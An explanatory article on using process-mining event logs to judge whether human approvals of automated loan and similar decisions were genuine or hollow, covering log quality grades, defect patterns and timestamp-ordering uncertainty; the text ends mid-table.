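# Event log defects and the reconstruction of human approvals

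## What an event log records and how an approval appears in it

An event log is a table in which an organization's software records the steps that people and programs take as they work. A bank's loan system, for example, adds one row when an application arrives, another when an employee opens the file and another when the money leaves the account. Most of these rows exist to keep the business running, but they also preserve the order of the steps, so auditors, regulators and managers use them to find out how somebody reached a decision.

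Logs matter most where an automated system recommends a decision and a person approves it. The person may have read the whole file or clicked a button without looking, and the log is often the main evidence of which happened. That evidence is indirect, and faults in the log can make a careful approval look careless, or the reverse.

Process mining, the analysis of event logs, dates from the late 1990s. By the time of van der Aalst and Carmona's *Process Mining Handbook* (2022), there were more than 40 commercial tools for it. Its users want to see how a process actually ran, which often differs from how the manual describes it.

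### Events, cases and traces

Each row of the log is an event, and most process mining tools need it to include at least a case (the instance of the process it belongs to, such as one loan application), an activity label (the name of the step, such as "Approved") and a timestamp (the date and time). Many logs also record a resource, which *Process Mining Manifesto* (van der Aalst, Adriansyah and colleagues) defines as the person or device that executes or initiates the activity. The resource on an approval can therefore be a person or a program.

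Suppose a lender uses a scoring model to recommend whether to grant a loan, and a loan officer has to approve each recommendation before the money goes out. One morning the model issues scores for two applications at the same moment and recommends a loan in both. In Case A the officer opens the file a few minutes later, reads it, checks the applicant's income and approves. In Case B the officer reaches the file at 10:20 and approves at once without reading anything. The cases are invented, so there is no doubt about what the officer did. An analyst with only the log would have to work it out from these rows:

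| Case | Activity label | Timestamp | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Score issued | 10:02:00 | Scoring model |
| A | File opened | 10:05:10 | Loan officer |
| A | Approved | 10:17:40 | Loan officer |
| A | Funds released | 10:18:00 | Payment system |

| Case | Activity label | Timestamp | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Score issued | 10:02:00 | Scoring model |
| B | File opened | 10:20:00 | Loan officer |
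| B | Approved | 10:20:03 | Loan officer |
| B | Funds released | 10:21:00 | Payment system |

In a real log, the rows of thousands of cases are mixed together. Process mining software selects all the events that belong to one case, sorts them by timestamp and lists their labels. The resulting sequence is called a trace. The trace for Case A is Score issued, File opened, Approved, Funds released. Adding the resource to each step turns the trace into a decision path: the model issued the score, the officer opened the file and gave approval, and the payment system released the funds. If two events have the same timestamp, sorting does not determine their order, so the software has to take the order from another source or pick one arbitrarily.

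Grouping events by case is also a choice. Van der Aalst and Carmona, whose teaching example is a log of pizza orders, show that one can instead collect all the events that involve one cook. Grouping the lender's events by officer in the same way gives a record of the officer's morning, in which the officer opens a file, approves the application, and then does the same with the next. Grouping by application shows how each application reached its outcome, while grouping by officer shows how much work one person did.

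### Discovery and conformance checking

Discovery derives a model of the process from the log alone. The simplest such model is a directly-follows graph, which has one node per activity label and an arrow from one label to another if the second came directly after the first in at least one case. The graph for Cases A and B would be a straight line of four nodes.

The graph is easy to misread when two steps can happen in either order. If some officers open the credit report before the payslips and others do the reverse, the graph has arrows in both directions, which form a loop. A reader could easily take the loop to mean that officers went back to re-read documents, even though every officer opened each document once. Van der Aalst and Carmona warn that these diagrams suggest repetitions that may not be in the data.

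Conformance checking compares the log with a model or rule. The rule can come from a process diagram, but van der Aalst and colleagues also include business rules and laws. The lender might require an officer to open the file before approving, and to approve before the funds leave. Both cases pass this check. Their traces are identical because a trace in this form keeps the labels and their order but drops the times. An auditor who checked only the sequence would not object to Case B.

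The difference appears only when the analyst goes back to the timestamps. Open time is the time between the recorded opening of a case file and the recorded decision:

open time = timestamp of "Approved" − timestamp of "File opened"

This gives 750 seconds for Case A and 3 seconds for Case B. The subtraction is valid only if the analyst has paired the right events. If an officer opens a file, closes it and opens it again before approving, either opening could be the starting point, and the log may not show which one belongs to the decision.

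### Genuine and hollow approvals

An approval is a person's recorded sign-off on a proposed decision, including a proposed refusal. A genuine approval comes from someone who examined the case and could have changed the outcome. A hollow approval appears in the log even though no examination that could have changed the outcome took place.

Data protection law draws a similar line. Under the UK GDPR, the United Kingdom's main data protection law, a decision is solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, and extra safeguards apply if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what meaningful involvement requires. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, have the authority to alter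 the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. This has to happen before the organization applies the decision to the person, and for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

Nothing on that list requires the reviewer to disagree. An officer who reads the file, finds the recommendation sound and approves it has made a genuine approval, even if the officer does this a hundred times in a row because the scoring model is good. A very high rate of agreement may still be a reason to look more closely at the approvals.

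Careful reading does not make an approval genuine if the reader has no power over the result. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), gives the example of an inmate who applies for parole. A prison officer handles a report that contains an algorithmic prediction of reoffending, but has no authority to change the prediction or the decision a judge makes with it. The officer could spend an hour on the report and sign it, and that would not make the approval genuine, but a log with perfect timestamps would show what looks like a long, careful review.

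Meaningful involvement also requires the reviewer's understanding, which the times in a log do not show. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), a legal commentary on earlier ICO guidance, doubted whether many machine-learning systems allow meaningful involvement, because reviewers may struggle to see how the inputs relate to the output.

### Inferring attention

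No event log records attention, so analysts infer it from what the software does record. Each of these signs has its own weakness.

The order of steps is the most basic. If the funds had left before the officer approved, the approval could not have affected the payment, however thorough the officer's examination was. But as Case B shows, an approval that came before the payment does not establish that anyone examined anything.

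The analyst uses open time, which is how long the file's window was open, to estimate how long the officer spent thinking about the file, but the two can differ. Three seconds is too short to read a loan file, but long enough to approve one that the officer had already studied on paper or discussed in a meeting. An open time of 750 seconds is long enough for a review, but the officer could also have spent it on a phone call with the file open on the screen.

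Some systems also log which documents the officer opened. This is more specific, since it distinguishes an officer who had the relevant facts in view, in the payslips and the credit report, from one who opened only a summary of the score. The officer may still not have read the documents they opened.

The resource attribute identifies who signed. If it gives a name or account, the analyst can check staff records to see whether that person had the authority to refuse, and can add up their workload. The AEPD calculates that a reviewer who must check 100 hundred-page reports a day has to get through 21 pages a minute. Each case in such a log may look normal, so the problem shows up only when the analyst groups the events by resource.

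Written reasons, where they exist, help in reconstructing a decision. ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit material on AI, asks organizations to log what reviewers decided, including any challenge to the system, and the considerations behind the final decision. If a lender keeps reasons only for overrides, it will have a written explanation from an officer who disagrees with the system but only a click from one who agrees after an equally careful review.

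Utah's electronic search warrants show how much an analyst can learn from open time. Police officers submit applications and judges approve or reject them, with no scoring model involved. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that judges approved half of the search warrants in 2016 within ten minutes of submission, but that figure included the time an application sat waiting. Later data added the time at which the judge began viewing the document.

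*Unwarranted Warrants?*, a Harvard Law Review article by de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), examines how judges review warrants. It reports that judges eventually approved 98% of the warrants, and over 93% on first submission. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds.

It is hard to tell whether that is too fast. The legal review journal Jotwell notes that the article acknowledges having no baseline for how long a review should take or how many applications judges ought to approve. The article also accepts that police officers probably learn what judges require and write their applications accordingly, which would raise the approval rate even if judges reviewed every application carefully. The approval rate alone is therefore weak evidence. The review times are stronger evidence, mainly because the study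 accounted for the warrants' length and complexity and still found signs that judges had not read many of them carefully or in full. Members of the Utah judiciary have disputed the study's conclusions (KSL NewsRadio, 2026).

### Two ways to be wrong

An analyst who sorts approvals into genuine and hollow can miss a hollow approval because the log makes it look genuine, or raise a false alarm because the log makes a genuine approval look hollow.

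Measuring the wrong interval in the lender's log can produce both errors at once. The first Utah figures count from "Score issued" to "Approved", which gives 940 seconds for Case A and 1,083 for Case B. Case B, the hollow approval, looks slower and more careful because it spent most of that time in a queue. A rule that flagged everything under 1,000 seconds would wrongly flag the officer's approval in Case A and miss the hollow one in Case B.

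Hollow approvals that go undetected harm the people whose cases are being decided. If nobody examined a refused applicant's file, the applicant lost the one chance for a person to notice a wrong income figure. If the applicant complains, the lender can produce a record of a human review that never took place.

After a false alarm, an officer who did the work faces a charge of rubber-stamping, with a table of times as the evidence, and may have little to answer it with. False alarms can also make the log less reliable for later use, because officers who learn that auditors look at open time have a reason to leave files open while they do something else. In *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) list employee workarounds, strategic behaviour, software configurations and missing documentation among the things that produce event logs.

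Cases A and B have unusually good records: times are given to the second, there are no gaps, and every "Approved" entry records a human act. Many real logs would rate lower for quality. Five kinds of defect can cause an analyst to make either error: coarse timestamps, batch-written records, missing events, ambiguous activity labels, and records written by the automated system itself.

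## Grading a log and listing its defects

An analyst can give a log an overall grade or check it against a list of known defects. Researchers have published schemes of both kinds, mainly for people who want to model a process accurately. Process mining software does not do this checking. Suriadi, Andrews and colleagues (2017) note in *Event Log Imperfection Patterns* that modelling tools will generally produce a result from any log they can read, whatever its quality.

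### Log maturity levels

The best-known grades come from the *Process Mining Manifesto* (van der Aalst and colleagues, 2011), which uses four criteria for event data. A log is trustworthy if one can safely assume that the recorded events happened and that their attributes are correct. It is complete if no events are missing within its scope. It has well-defined semantics if the meaning of each event is clear. It is safe if the organization has dealt with privacy and security, which includes telling the people whose work is logged what the log records and how the organization uses it.

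From these criteria the Manifesto derives five log maturity levels, marked with stars:

| Level | Quality of the records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ★★★★★ | Automatic, systematic and safe recording; trustworthy and complete; every event and attribute has a defined meaning | Semantically annotated logs of process management systems |
| ★★★★ | Automatic and systematic recording; trustworthy and complete; the system has explicit notions of case and activity | Logs of traditional workflow systems |
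| ★★★ | Automatic but unsystematic recording; trustworthy, not necessarily complete | Tables in business administration software, logs of customer management systems |
| ★★ | Automatic recording as a by-product; coverage varies and people can bypass the system | Logs of document management systems, service engineers' worksheets |
| ★ | Typically records kept by hand; events may be missing or may not match reality | Notes on paper files, paper medical records |

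"Semantically annotated" means that each event and attribute refers to an entry in an ontology, a formal dictionary of terms. A workflow system is software that routes each case from one step to the next. The Manifesto's example of a three-star log comes from Philips Healthcare, whose medical devices record events because developers added code that prints messages. The records match what the machines did, but nobody decided systematically which events to cover or what each should mean.

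Van der Aalst and colleagues consider logs with three or more stars fit for process mining. Analysts can run the same techniques on logs with one or two stars, but the Manifesto says that the results are not trustworthy and that mining one-star logs makes little sense.

The levels also affect what an auditor can infer from an event's presence or absence. In a three-star log, a recorded approval presumably took place, but a missing "File opened" is weak evidence that the file wasn't opened, because the log may be incomplete. At four stars, a missing event is evidence that the step didn't happen. At two stars, neither inference is safe. A lender's loan system would normally earn four stars if it takes every application through fixed steps. But if officers can bypass the system by approving applications by email and having a clerk enter the approval later, the log fits the two-star description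 better.

The Manifesto describes the levels in words but gives no procedure for measuring them, so two analysts could grade the same log differently. Each level also combines several properties, so a log with precisely defined labels but many missing events has no obvious place on the scale.

### Later scales

Later schemes replace the verbal levels with measurements. *A Framework for Data-Driven Process Optimization* (Xevelonakis, Moser and Hummel, 2025) presents the Process Data Quality Maturity Model. The model first assigns a level from 0 to 3, based only on which fields the organization collects. Level 2 requires a case identifier, a timestamp and an activity label, and level 3 adds data such as the user's identity.

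The analyst then scores the data from 0 to 10 on seven dimensions and takes a weighted average. Completeness and correctness count for 20% each. Credibility, consistency and interoperability (how well the systems involved exchange data) count for 15% each, and availability and timeliness for 7.5% each. The analyst calculates most of the scores but bases the credibility score on interviews with people who use the data.

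Xevelonakis and colleagues tried the model on one financial process at a large Swiss retailer, using 529,787 rows of event data. The process reached level 3 and scored 8.31 out of 10, though they acknowledge that they cannot yet say what score is high enough. They regard the result as similar to the organization's 3.97 out of 5 on a broader model of digital maturity. That agreement only weakly supports the log's accuracy, because the broader model measures how digital an organization is, not whether its records are true.

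The average can hide the fault an auditor cares about. The retailer's process scored a perfect 10 for interoperability because it ran in a single system, but only 6.5 for consistency because its activity descriptions were inconsistent. Someone studying approvals depends on those descriptions and gains little from the interoperability score.

The model's check for missing resources has a similar weakness. It gives 7.5 out of 10 if fewer than 1% of events lack a resource. Suppose each case in a log has 200 events, one of them an approval, and the software omits the resource from every approval and no other event. Then 0.5% of events lack a resource, so the log scores 7.5 even though it doesn't identify any approvers.

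In the master's thesis *Data Quality Challenges of Event Logs for Process Mining*, Sorer (2024) instead builds a dashboard to detect specific problems with completeness, accuracy, validity, interpretability and relevancy. Sorer tested it on synthetic logs with planted defects, on public logs that included one of loan applications, and on data from an Austrian IT service provider. The synthetic logs make this a better test of detection than the Swiss case because Sorer knew which defects the dashboard should find. Sorer reports that it identified a wide range of problems.

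The thesis treats missing resources in several rows as a minor problem compared with missing timestamps. Process mining algorithms cannot run without timestamps, so that ranking makes sense for drawing a process model. But a missing resource can be just as damaging to an audit of approvals, because the auditor then does not know whose authority or workload to check.

An older scheme by Mans and colleagues (2012), which Suriadi and colleagues summarize, is more useful for assessing timestamps. It covers their granularity, how directly the system recorded them and whether they are correct, as well as the level of detail at which a log describes events. A precise timestamp can still be incorrect. If a clerk enters yesterday's approval today, the system may record the time of data entry to the second, even though the officer made the decision a day earlier.

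### The grid of 27 defects

A low grade does not identify the fault. Bose, Mans and van der Aalst (2013), in *Wanna Improve Process Mining Results?*, classify faults by crossing four kinds of problem with nine parts of a log. Data can be missing, incorrect, imprecise (too coarse for the purpose) or irrelevant (of no use to the analysis as it stands). The nine parts are:

- cases
- events
- the relationship between an event and its case
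- case attributes, such as the loan amount
- an event's position in the trace
- activity names
- timestamps
- resources
- other event attributes

Not every combination makes sense, so the grid has 27 classes instead of 36. All nine parts can be missing or incorrect, which gives 18 classes. Seven can be imprecise, all except cases and events themselves. Only cases and events can be irrelevant, which adds the last two. Applied to the lender's "Approved" event, some of the classes would look like this:

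| Part | Missing | Incorrect | Imprecise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | No application number | Another applicant's application | The applicant's name only, although the applicant has two applications |
| Activity name | No label | "Approved" for a refused loan | "Processed", for approvals and refusals alike |
| Timestamp | No time | 10:17:40 for an approval at 11:17:40 | The date only |
| Resource | No resource | A colleague's account | "Loan officer", without a name |

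Some of these defects, such as empty fields, are easy to see in the log, but a wrong time looks like a correct one unless it conflicts with something else. The grid does not show how many events a defect affects, so an analyst cannot use it to estimate how much of a log is faulty.

### Eleven recurring patterns

The grid helps an analyst name a defect after finding it. *Object-centric event-data imperfection patterns* (Sadeghianasl, Wynn and colleagues, 2026) points out that such frameworks usually deal with single attributes of single records and offer no guidance on finding the defects in a log. Suriadi and colleagues tried to fill that gap with 11 patterns, each a fault that several practitioners or researchers had met in more than one log or data source. They describe how each pattern arises, how it affects an analysis, how to detect and repair it, and what harm the repair might cause.

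The examples in this table are invented ones from the lender:

| Pattern | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form-based Event Capture | Every entry on a form gets the time of submission | The income check and the approval both carry the time 10:17:40 |
| Inadvertent Time Travel | A wrong time puts events in the wrong order | An approval just after midnight carries the previous day's date |
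| Unanchored Event | The analyst's software misreads the format of the timestamp | It reads 3 April as 4 March |
| Scattered Event | Information about an event is hidden in the attributes of others | A comment on the approval mentions a call to the applicant |
| Elusive Case | Events have no explicit link to their case | "File opened" has no application number |
| Scattered Case | Other systems hold some of the steps in a case | The officer reads payslips in a separate archive |
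| Collateral Events | Several events refer to one step | One click produces "Approved", "Status changed" and "Letter queued" |
| Polluted Label | Labels for one step include details that vary | "Approved 4411" and "Approved 4412" |
| Distorted Label | Labels differ through errors in spelling or format | "Approved" and "Aproved" |
| Synonymous Labels | Different labels mean the same step | One branch uses "Approved" and another "Signed off" |
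| Homonymous Label | One label covers different steps | "Reviewed" means reading the file or checking the address |

Even a small fault of this kind can hide a lack of authority. *Process-Data Quality* (ter Hofstede, Koschmider and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a log refers to the same person in several ways, including "Andrews, R" and "R. Andrews". After merging the names, the analyst finds that this person was not authorized to perform one of the recorded activities. If that activity were an approval, an auditor working from the original log could easily have missed the problem.

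Suriadi and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and it has a gap that matters for approvals. None of the 11 patterns specifically covers a record that software writes under a person's name. In the grid, such a record would count as an incorrect resource, or as an incorrect event if no approval took place.

### Events that involve several objects

Traditional event logs assign each event to a single case, which is often a simplification. One approval at the lender might involve an applicant, an application and a credit report. Object-centric logs instead link each event to any number of objects, such as people or documents, and can also link the objects to one another.

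Sadeghianasl and colleagues describe eight patterns that affect the objects and these links. In Object Clones, one real thing has several identifiers, and in Dissociative Object, several real things share one. A Misinformed Object has contradictory attributes, such as a patient under 20 whose hospital care is funded by an old-age pension. A Transmogrifying Object changes in an impossible way, such as when a patient's recorded age falls from 24 to 21. Lost Relative is a missing link between two objects, and Cuckoo's Egg is a wrong one. Lost Memory is a missing link between an object and an event, and False Memory is a wrong one. Of the eight, only Lost Memory is related to one of the earlier 11 patterns, Elusive Case.

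The faulty links can make a decision look less careful or more careful to an auditor than it was. If the log does not connect a credit report to its application, an officer who read the report appears to have decided without it, which could cause a false alarm. If the software attaches an officer's review and approval to the wrong application, the log shows a careful decision on an application that nobody examined.

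Sadeghianasl and colleagues checked ten real data sets, five public and five private, for the patterns. Lost Relative appeared in five of them and each of the other patterns in two to four. The findings from the private data are firmer because experts or reference documents confirmed them, while automated methods found only possible cases in the public data. In a survey of 24 process mining specialists, 21 of them academics, at least 18 had seen each pattern. However, the survey took place in early 2023, when few people had much experience with object-centric logs.

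The researchers also planted six of the patterns, one at a time, in a public log of loan applications from a Dutch financial institution, altering 10% of the traces each time. Their methods detected between 81% and 100% of the planted faults. But for Object Clones, only 13% of the flagged items were real faults, because many applications in that log had the same attributes. An analyst who merged every flagged pair would mostly combine separate applications and could mix up their approvals.

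### Why a good grade is not enough

Case B, in which the officer approved a loan three seconds after opening the file and read nothing, could come from a four-star or five-star log. The officer clicked the button at 10:20:03, so the record is correct, and no event is missing. The lender could also define "Approved" exactly, such as "an authorized officer confirmed the recommendation", and Case B would meet that definition. The approval is still hollow, but a log's maturity level describes how well it records the events it is meant to capture, and reading the file is not one of them.

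A low grade can be misleading too. The Manifesto places notes on paper files at the bottom of its scale. But an officer's handwritten calculation of whether the applicant could afford the repayments would be better evidence of an examination than anything in the workflow log, provided the auditor could establish who wrote it and when.

The other problem with grades is that they cover the whole log, while a question about approvals depends on a few fields. Ter Hofstede and colleagues describe high-quality data as fit for purpose and argue that the right data to collect depends on the aim of the analysis. Van der Aalst and colleagues want concrete questions to guide the extraction of a log, because the database behind a large company's administration can contain thousands of tables. A narrow question also saves effort. Many projects spend 60% to 80% of their effort on preparing the data, according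 to a survey of 289 process mining users that ter Hofstede and colleagues cite.

Analysts do not always know at the start which data they need. Ter Hofstede and colleagues give the example of late deliveries that may be due to a particular shipping company, which nobody can discover from a log that omits the company. Similarly, an auditor of approvals might learn only by talking to officers that they read long files on paper, and would then have to look for printing records.

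### Grading the lender's log for one question

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the officer who approved each loan examined the case and could have changed the outcome. The approval's time, label and resource and the "File opened" event are all relevant, and the auditor can grade these four items separately. Assume that the loan system automatically records the time of each click, that only an officer's click can create an "Approved" event, and that the log contains only the columns in the tables for Cases A and B.

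| Item | What the auditor needs | What the log provides | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of "Approved" | The moment of the decision, to within a few seconds | A time to the second | Sufficient |
| Label "Approved" | A single meaning, that a person signed off | A label that only an officer's click creates | Sufficient |
| Resource for "Approved" | An identifiable person | "Loan officer", which is a role | Insufficient |
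| "File opened" | The time of the opening and the documents the officer viewed | A time to the second, but no list of documents | Partly sufficient |

The log would do well on most general scales, but its weak point is the resource data. Without a name or an account, the auditor cannot check the officer's authority or workload. The loan system may well store the account in another table, and if so, the auditor can solve the problem by extracting the log again.

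The "File opened" event is good enough to show that the officer in Case B could not have read the file on screen between opening and approving it. It is less helpful for Case A, because the log does not show which documents the officer viewed. The grades rate the evidence rather than the officer, so both cases receive the same four grades even though one approval is genuine and the other hollow.

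Averaging the grades would be a mistake, because a precise approval time doesn't help in calculating open time if the system stores only a date for the opening of the file. The grades also depend on the question. If the auditor wanted to know only whether the approval came before the payment, the time of "Funds released" would need a grade instead of the time of "File opened".

Quality can also vary within one log. If the lender began recording file openings only after a software update in March, the auditor would have to grade approvals made before the update separately from those made after it.

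## Coarse and wrong timestamps, and the order of approval and action

An approval is meaningless if the officer gives it after the money has left the account. To find these late approvals, an auditor compares the time of "Approved" with the time of "Funds released" in each case. The gap is only 20 seconds in Case A and 57 seconds in Case B, so a small error in either timestamp can reverse the recorded order. If the log records only dates, it may not show which event came first.

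### How the order goes wrong

A timestamp error that moves the approval earlier or the release later can hide a late approval, while an error in the opposite direction can make a timely approval look late.

Some systems record only the date of a step. Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst (2020), in *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data*, say this is especially common where people work on paper and digitize the records later. Software that needs a full timestamp may then fill in midnight. This is worse than leaving the time blank, because the log now appears to show the order of events. An approval dated 3 April becomes 3 April, 00:00:00, which puts it before every release that day, even if the officer approved the loan after the release. If only the release lacks a time, every same-day approval looks late.

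Several faults can combine in one case. Van der Aalst and Santos (2021), in *May I Take Your Order?*, imagine a nurse who takes a blood sample at 16:55 but enters it at 17:55, when her shift ends. The patient's insurer approves an operation at 17:15, which the system records automatically. The patient has an X-ray that evening, but the hospital records only the date. The log puts the X-ray first, then the approval, then the blood sample, the reverse of what happened.

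Merging systems that record times with different precision can also make events appear in the wrong order. *Enhancing Event Log Quality* (Fischer, Goel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hospital admission recorded at 10:23:12 and a doctor's examination recorded only to the hour, as 10:00:00, so the examination seems to come first. Coarse times don't obscure the order if the steps are far enough apart. In an example log of airline compensation claims from van der Aalst and Santos, a decision is dated 21 May, with no time, and the payment is recorded at 16:52:37 on 22 May, so their order is clear.

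Separate clocks can also reverse the recorded order. Suppose the lender's payment system has its own clock, which is 30 seconds slow. It then records the release in Case A at 10:17:30 instead of 10:18:00, so the release seems to come 10 seconds before the approval. An auditor can rely on the order only if the gap between the two times is larger than the maximum possible difference between the clocks.

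Bose and colleagues report that X-ray machines record events to the millisecond, but that the times may be wrong because of separate clocks and buffering (holding events in memory before writing them to the log). They warn that such errors can make cause and effect appear reversed. For example, suppose an officer approves a loan at 13:45 and the payment follows at 13:50. If the software records the approval as happening at 13:59, the payment seems to have prompted the approval.

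Manual entry causes similar delays. Van der Aa, Leopold and Weidlich (2020), in *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking*, mention healthcare staff who record their work only at the end of a shift. A loan officer who did this would appear to have approved most loans after they were paid out.

Back-dating instead moves an approval earlier in the log. An officer who approved a loan by phone at 10:00 might enter the approval at 16:00 and honestly give the time as 10:00. Another officer might enter the same time to hide that nobody approved the loan until after the money was released. The timestamp is the same in both cases, but if the system also stores the time of entry, the auditor can at least identify the approvals that officers entered after the release and ask about them.

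Two of the 11 patterns that Suriadi and colleagues describe can produce much larger errors. One is Inadvertent Time Travel, which often results from a slip around midnight. Suppose the money leaves at 23:50 on 3 April and the officer approves the loan at 00:10 on 4 April, 20 minutes too late. If the officer types the new time with the old date, the log shows an approval at 00:10 on 3 April, 23 hours and 40 minutes before the money left.

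The other is the Unanchored Event, a misread date format. Suppose the release was on 2 April and the approval on 3 April. If the loan system writes the approval date as 03/04 and the software reads the month first, the approval appears to have happened on 4 March, 29 days before the release. The software cannot misread dates after the 12th this way, because there is no 13th month. A log with this fault can therefore contain many correct dates and pass a quick check.

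### How common ties are

Two logs from the Business Process Intelligence (BPI) Challenge, a contest in which analysts study real event data, give some idea of how often events share a timestamp. The 2011 log covers the diagnosis and treatment of cancer patients at a Dutch academic hospital (Bose and van der Aalst, *Analysis of Patient Treatment Procedures*). The 2012 log covers loan applications at a Dutch financial institution (Adriansyah and Buijs, *Mining Process Performance from Event Logs*). Folz-Weinstein, Rennert and colleagues (2025) report in *eST² Miner* that 87% of events in the hospital log and 5% in the loan log have the same timestamp as the event before them.

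Folz-Weinstein and colleagues credit these figures to van der Aalst and Santos, but van der Aalst and Santos's paper does not contain them, so it is unclear who counted the events and how. The 5% is plausible. Van der Aa and colleagues found that 25,369 of the 262,200 events in the 2012 log, or 9.7%, share a timestamp with another event in the same case. In a tied pair, only the second event has the same timestamp as its predecessor, so if all the ties were pairs, about 4.8% of events would share their predecessor's timestamp. Larger ties would raise that share somewhat. Van der Aa and colleagues did not analyze the hospital log, so their counts cannot be used to check the 87%.

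Even a small share of tied events can affect many cases. At least one tie occurs in 38.3% of cases in the 2012 log, 93.4% in a log from the 2014 challenge, and 6.1% in a log of traffic fines. These figures include ties between any events, so an auditor has to count separately how often an approval ties with the action it was meant to authorize.

### Counting the possible orders

If *k* events have the same timestamp, they could have happened in *k*! orders, where *k*! is *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. Two tied events allow 2 orders, four allow 24 and ten allow 3,628,800. When a case has several separate ties, the total is the product of the numbers for each tie, so two tied pairs allow 2 × 2 = 4 orders. Such a case has only a partial order, which means the log shows the order of some events but not others.

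Van der Aalst and Santos used a purchasing log of 2,654 cases to show how many event orderings coarse timestamps allow. They rounded the times to weeks and, for each case, randomly drew ten possible orderings of its events. This increased the number of different traces from 685 to 8,864.

An auditor of approvals can ignore most of this variety, because the auditor only needs to know whether the approval came before the release. If all four steps of a loan case have the same date, 24 orders are possible, and only one matches the lender's process exactly. The approval comes before the release in 12 of these orders and after it in the other 12.

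This makes it easy to calculate bounds for a whole log. Suppose a log of 1,000 cases records only dates. In 570 cases the approval has an earlier date than the release, in 30 it has a later date, and in 400 the dates are the same. If every same-date approval was timely, there were 30 late approvals. If every one of them was late, there were 430:

lowest share = 30 / 1,000 = 3%

highest share = (30 + 400) / 1,000 = 43%

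This range would not shrink if the auditor added more cases of the same kind, as a statistical margin of error would. It also depends on the dates being right, because a few back-dated approvals among the 570 would make even the lower bound too low.

The auditor can narrow the range with more information about the 400 ties. Suppose the payment system recorded exact times, and 50 of those loans were released before any officer had started work that day. The officers approved those loans on the same date, so the approvals must have come after the release. The lower bound then rises to 80 cases, or 8%.

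### Best and worst cases

The same approach works for a complete process model. In *Mining Uncertain Event Data in Process Mining*, Pegoraro and van der Aalst (2019) keep doubtful records in the log and state the doubt explicitly, where many other methods filter them out or correct them. In principle, the check has four steps:

1. The analyst replaces each doubtful value with all the values it could have. A date becomes the interval from one midnight to the next, and an unclear activity label becomes a set of labels. A question mark identifies an event that may not have happened at all.
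2. Choosing one value for each doubtful item and sorting the events by time gives one possible trace, which Pegoraro and van der Aalst call a realization.
3. Conformance checking software aligns each realization with the model. It pairs the recorded events with the model's steps as well as it can and counts the events and steps that have no partner.
4. The lowest count among the realizations is the best case, and the highest is the worst.

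Suppose that in Case C the scoring model issues its score and the officer opens the file on 2 April, both with exact times, while "Approved" and "Funds released" have only the date 3 April. The order of the last two events is unknown, so there are two realizations. If the approval came first, all four events match the process model and the deviation count is 0. If the release came first, the software can match only three events, leaving one event and one step of the process model unmatched, so the count is 2. Case C therefore has between 0 and 2 deviations.

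The auditor cannot tell from this range which result is more likely. Pegoraro and van der Aalst call this strong uncertainty, meaning that the analyst knows the possible values but not their probabilities. With weak uncertainty, the analyst knows the probabilities as well.

Adding up the best and worst cases across a log can make the range too wide. If the payment system's clock is slow, it is probably slow by a similar amount for every loan, so a worst case that assumes a slow clock for some loans and a fast one for others may be impossible.

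### Estimating which order is more likely

Van der Aa and colleagues use the rest of the log to estimate a probability for each possible order. If officers nearly always approve before the release when the order is known, that order is probably also the right one in a tied case. They compare three ways of measuring this:

- The trace equivalence model looks for cases without ties that have exactly the same sequence of steps. The share of such cases is the probability of that order.
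- The N-gram model looks at short runs of events. With *N* = 2, it estimates how often each step directly follows the one before it and multiplies the results along the trace.
- The weak order model takes each pair of steps and finds the share of cases in which one comes at any point before the other. It then multiplies the shares for all the pairs.

The software then checks each order against the process model and weights the result by the order's probability:

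expected conformance = Σ P(order) × conformance(order)

If an order that fits the model perfectly has a probability of 0.95 and the only other order scores 0, the expected conformance is 0.95.

To test the method, van der Aa and colleagues generated logs of 1,000 cases each from 500 artificial process models. They added, swapped or removed events in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the cases, producing 2,000 logs. They then cut the timestamps to the minute, so about half of the cases had events with the same timestamp, and compared their estimates with the results for the original order.

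The N-gram model with *N* = 2 did best overall. Its average error for tied cases was 0.032 on a conformance scale from 0 to 1, 59% lower than the 0.078 from treating all orders as equally likely. For whole logs, its error was 0.003, compared with 0.043 from treating all orders as equally likely and 0.023 from leaving out every case with a tie.

Van der Aa and colleagues also tested the models on the 2012 and 2014 BPI logs and the log of traffic fines. The N-gram model had less than half the error of the weak order model on the 2014 log (0.088 against 0.210), but the weak order model did better on the 2012 log. These results are weaker evidence than those from the artificial logs because nobody knows the true order of the tied events, so the researchers had to treat the order in the file as correct.

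In the lender's log of 1,000 cases, the approval came first in 570 of the 600 cases with a known order, or 95%. A simple estimate along these lines would apply the same 95% to the 400 ties and count 20 of them as late. The result depends heavily on what the auditor does with the ties:

| Treatment of the 400 same-date cases | Late approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Count all as timely | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
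| Leave them out | 30 of 600 | 5% |
| Split them like the other 600 | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Treat both orders as equally likely | 230 of 1,000 | 23% |
| Count all as late | 430 of 1,000 | 43% |

Both results of 5% assume that the tied cases resemble the rest, so they do not confirm each other. Van der Aa and colleagues state a similar assumption, that uncertainty about the order arises independently of how the process ran. This is doubtful in a log with only dates, because the tied cases are the fast ones, with approval and release on the same day. They may include the urgent loans, for which staff have the most reason to pay first and get the approval afterwards.

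Even a good estimate would describe the tied cases only as a group. An auditor could use it to decide whether to investigate further, but not to accuse a particular officer of approving a particular loan too late.

### Testing the timestamps

Before relying on any order, an auditor can look for signs that the times are wrong. Dixit, Suriadi and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and interactive repair of event ordering imperfection in process logs*, developed indicators that use timestamps to find ordering faults, which an analyst can then repair with knowledge of the process. They evaluated the approach on two public logs. Fischer and colleagues draw on earlier work, including this study, and define 15 measures of timestamp quality. Several are useful for checking the order of approval and action:

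| What to look for | Possible fault | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
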